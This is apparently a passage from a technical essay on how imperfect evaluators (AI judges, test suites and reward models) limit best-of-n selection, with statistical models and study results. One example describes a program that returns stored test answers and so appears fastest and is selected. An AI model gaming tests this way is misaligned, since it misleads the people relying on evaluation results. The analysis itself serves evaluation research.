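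Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research) then rated ideas on the same scale. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The judges scored most ideas in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

Best-of-n requires an evaluator to choose among ideas for the same problem, and evaluators did worse at this. Bao and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated differently and checked which idea each evaluator preferred.

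| Evaluator | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B trained on scientists' ratings, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |

Guessing would match the scientist half the time. In 26,731 conference submissions, two human reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. The model in the bottom row did better than that after Bao and colleagues trained it on the survey's own ratings.

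If opinions and scores are jointly normal, a match rate of q corresponds to a correlation of sin(π(q − ½)). A match rate of 55% gives a correlation of 0.16, so the top scorer of 1,000 ideas would be about 0.5 standard deviations above average in the scientist's opinion. The top scorer of a million ideas would be only 0.8 above. With a match rate of 69%, the top scorer of 1,000 would be 1.8 standard deviations above average. On these figures, raising the match rate from 55% to 69% improves the selected idea far more than generating a thousand times as many ideas.

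The survey measured how closely the judges agreed with scientists, but not the tail of the judges' errors. A judge that gives nearly every idea a 6 or a 7 can't overrate one by much on that scale, and it usually fails by missing an excellent idea. The scientists' ratings are also a proxy for quality. Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, so a judge could disagree with them and be right about an unfamiliar idea. The three judges date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

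### Flawed test suites

A test suite makes few errors, but each one is as large as the scale allows. If a correct program is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, the error is zero until a wrong program passes every test, and then it is 1. Let p be the share of programs that are correct and f the share of incorrect programs that pass. If all correct programs pass, the chance that a passing program is correct is

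p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose f, the share of incorrect programs that pass the tests, is one in a thousand. On an easy task where 30% of programs are correct, a program that passes has a 99.8% chance of being correct. On a hard task where one program in 10,000 is correct, that chance is 9%. Generating more programs makes it more likely that one will pass, but doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Requiring programs to also pass a second test suite, with the same error rate and gaps unrelated to the first's, would raise the chance from 9% to 99%.

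When the tests also produce a score, such as speed, the damage can grow with n, and a fault rate low enough to protect small batches may give little protection in large ones. Suppose genuine programs run at most ten times as fast as the original, but one program in 100,000 returns stored answers to the test cases and appears a thousand times as fast. A batch of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing such a program. A batch of a million almost always contains one, and it is selected because it appears fastest.

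### Harder selection on real answers

Gui and colleagues also studied what happens as n grows on real problems. They write the expected value of the winner as

∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1,

where Q(u) is the average true value of outputs at score quantile u. With 64 candidates, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. The winner's value can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, so that higher-scoring outputs are worse on average. The formula uses only the ranking of scores, so one pool of scored answers gives the result for every n up to the size of the pool.

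In their largest comparison, Gui and colleagues used a public collection of answers by four language models, with 32 answers to each question. The questions covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task. For each combination, the researchers compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the average accuracy of all 32.

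The top four were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming tasks, where this happened with nearly half of the reward models. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2, then fell 6 percentage points by n = 32. With Starling-RM-7B and InternLM2-7B, it fell from the start and ended about 17 points below a random pick.

The highest-scoring incorrect programs were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs, and more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation. This kind of error depends on the output and not on luck, although Gui and colleagues didn't test whether these traits caused the high scores. The failure also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus's top four were 13 points more accurate than average for programs by Llama 3 8B, and 13 points less accurate for programs by Claude 3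 Haiku.

The six reward models ranked a correct program above an incorrect one in only 39% to 54% of pairs, so they were unreliable on ordinary programs too, and their failures don't show a hidden defect in the extreme tail. Across all 65 combinations, this ranking accuracy was about as good as the new tail measure at predicting where a limit on n would help. When Gui and colleagues chose a limit using half the data and tested it on the other half, it raised accuracy by 9 points in the six bad combinations and by less than 1 point on average across all 65.

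A second set of experiments used larger pools, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writing 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it, making 16 conditions across the two problem sets. Accuracy showed a statistically clear decline as n grew in only one condition. When Tulu-3 8B scored the competition answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 0.06 by n = 256, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.09.

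Accuracy probably declined at least partly because removing the question also put the answer in an unfamiliar format, as if a user had written it. When Gui and colleagues kept the normal format and put "[Question omitted]" in place of the question, accuracy peaked at n = 96 and the decline after that was too small to distinguish from chance. This makes it doubtful that the original decline occurred because Tulu couldn't judge an answer without its question. That decline also began at about the 75th percentile of scores, so Tulu was scoring even fairly ordinary answers wrongly.

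### Correct answers against incorrect ones

Yano and colleagues explain a decline as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Their formula for the point at which the incorrect side catches up takes four steps:

1. If a share p of answers is correct, n samples contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones.
2. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the correct answers exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones.
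3. If scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Ignoring p, this applies to both sides.
4. Setting the two highest scores equal gives

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where c stands for correct and w for wrong.

A crossover of this kind requires correct answers to score higher on average and incorrect answers to vary more. As the batch grows, the difference in spread comes to matter more than the difference in means in determining which answer scores highest. This doesn't require heavy tails, because the evaluator's error depends on the answer's value.

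On school mathematics problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model gave correct answers a mean score of 6.4 with variance 2.2, and incorrect answers a mean of 2.5 with variance 7.5. The formula puts the crossover at about 125 samples. The expected top scores for normal distributions with these means and variances are:

| Answers of each kind | Top correct score | Top incorrect score |
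|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| 10,000 | 12.1 | 13.0 |

The two sides actually become equal at around 630 answers of each kind, because √(2 ln n) overstates the highest of n normal draws. Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough scale, not the best batch size.

The formula is also very sensitive to small differences in variance. For the same reward model on competition problems answered by Pythia-12B, the variances were 19 and 20, which puts the crossover beyond 10^300 samples. The scores in the first example are also skewed low, so some of the incorrect answers' extra variance comes from very low scores that could never be selected.

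This helps explain why average accuracy kept rising up to 8,192 samples, even though the theory predicts an eventual decline for about 71% of the problems. In those problems, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger variance.

| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Declining problems, n = 32 | Declining problems, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
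| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Taking 256 times as many samples gained only 3 to 6 percentage points. The falls in the last two columns look steeper than they would in a fresh sample, because Yano and colleagues grouped those problems together for showing a decline. A sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 usually contains the pool's highest-scoring answer, so that answer largely determines the result for each problem, and the grouping picked out problems where it was wrong.

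Yano and colleagues also tried stopping sampling early. Their method fits two normal distributions to the scores as they arrive, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers, and stops once n passes the estimated crossover. With a budget of 8,192 samples, it saved 21% to 32% of them for the four reward models in the table. Overall accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point, and accuracy on the declining problems rose by 2 to 6 points.

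Even when correct answers have the heavier tail of scores, an imperfect evaluator makes the failure rate fall slowly as samples are added. With a perfect evaluator, the failure rate falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−np), where n is the number of samples and p is the chance that each is correct. If scores are normally distributed and vary more among correct answers than wrong ones, it falls only as n^(1 − σ_c²/σ_w²), apart from slower-changing factors, where σ_c² and σ_w² are the score variances for correct and wrong answers. For one Skywork model on competition problems, these variances were 35 and 22, which gives n^(−0.59), so ten times as many samples would cut the failure rate to about a quarter.

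### Bounded values and finite pools

All these experiments score an answer as correct or incorrect, so no answer can be worth more than 1. They therefore test the evaluator's errors but not whether value is heavy-tailed. If one program in a thousand were worth a thousand times the typical one, a reward model with these errors might still find it, or might rank it below a program that is well documented but doesn't work. Finding out would require outputs whose value varies by orders of magnitude and accurate measurements of the value of those that score highest.

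The size of the pools also limits what they can show about larger batches. The collection that Yano and colleagues used contains about 29 million answers, divided into 2,878 pools of 10,000, each from one model answering one problem. If one answer in a million triggered a fault that gave it an enormous score, about 29 pools would contain such an answer, and average accuracy would change by at most about 1 percentage point. In a batch of ten million answers to a single problem, an answer that triggered the fault would almost always win.
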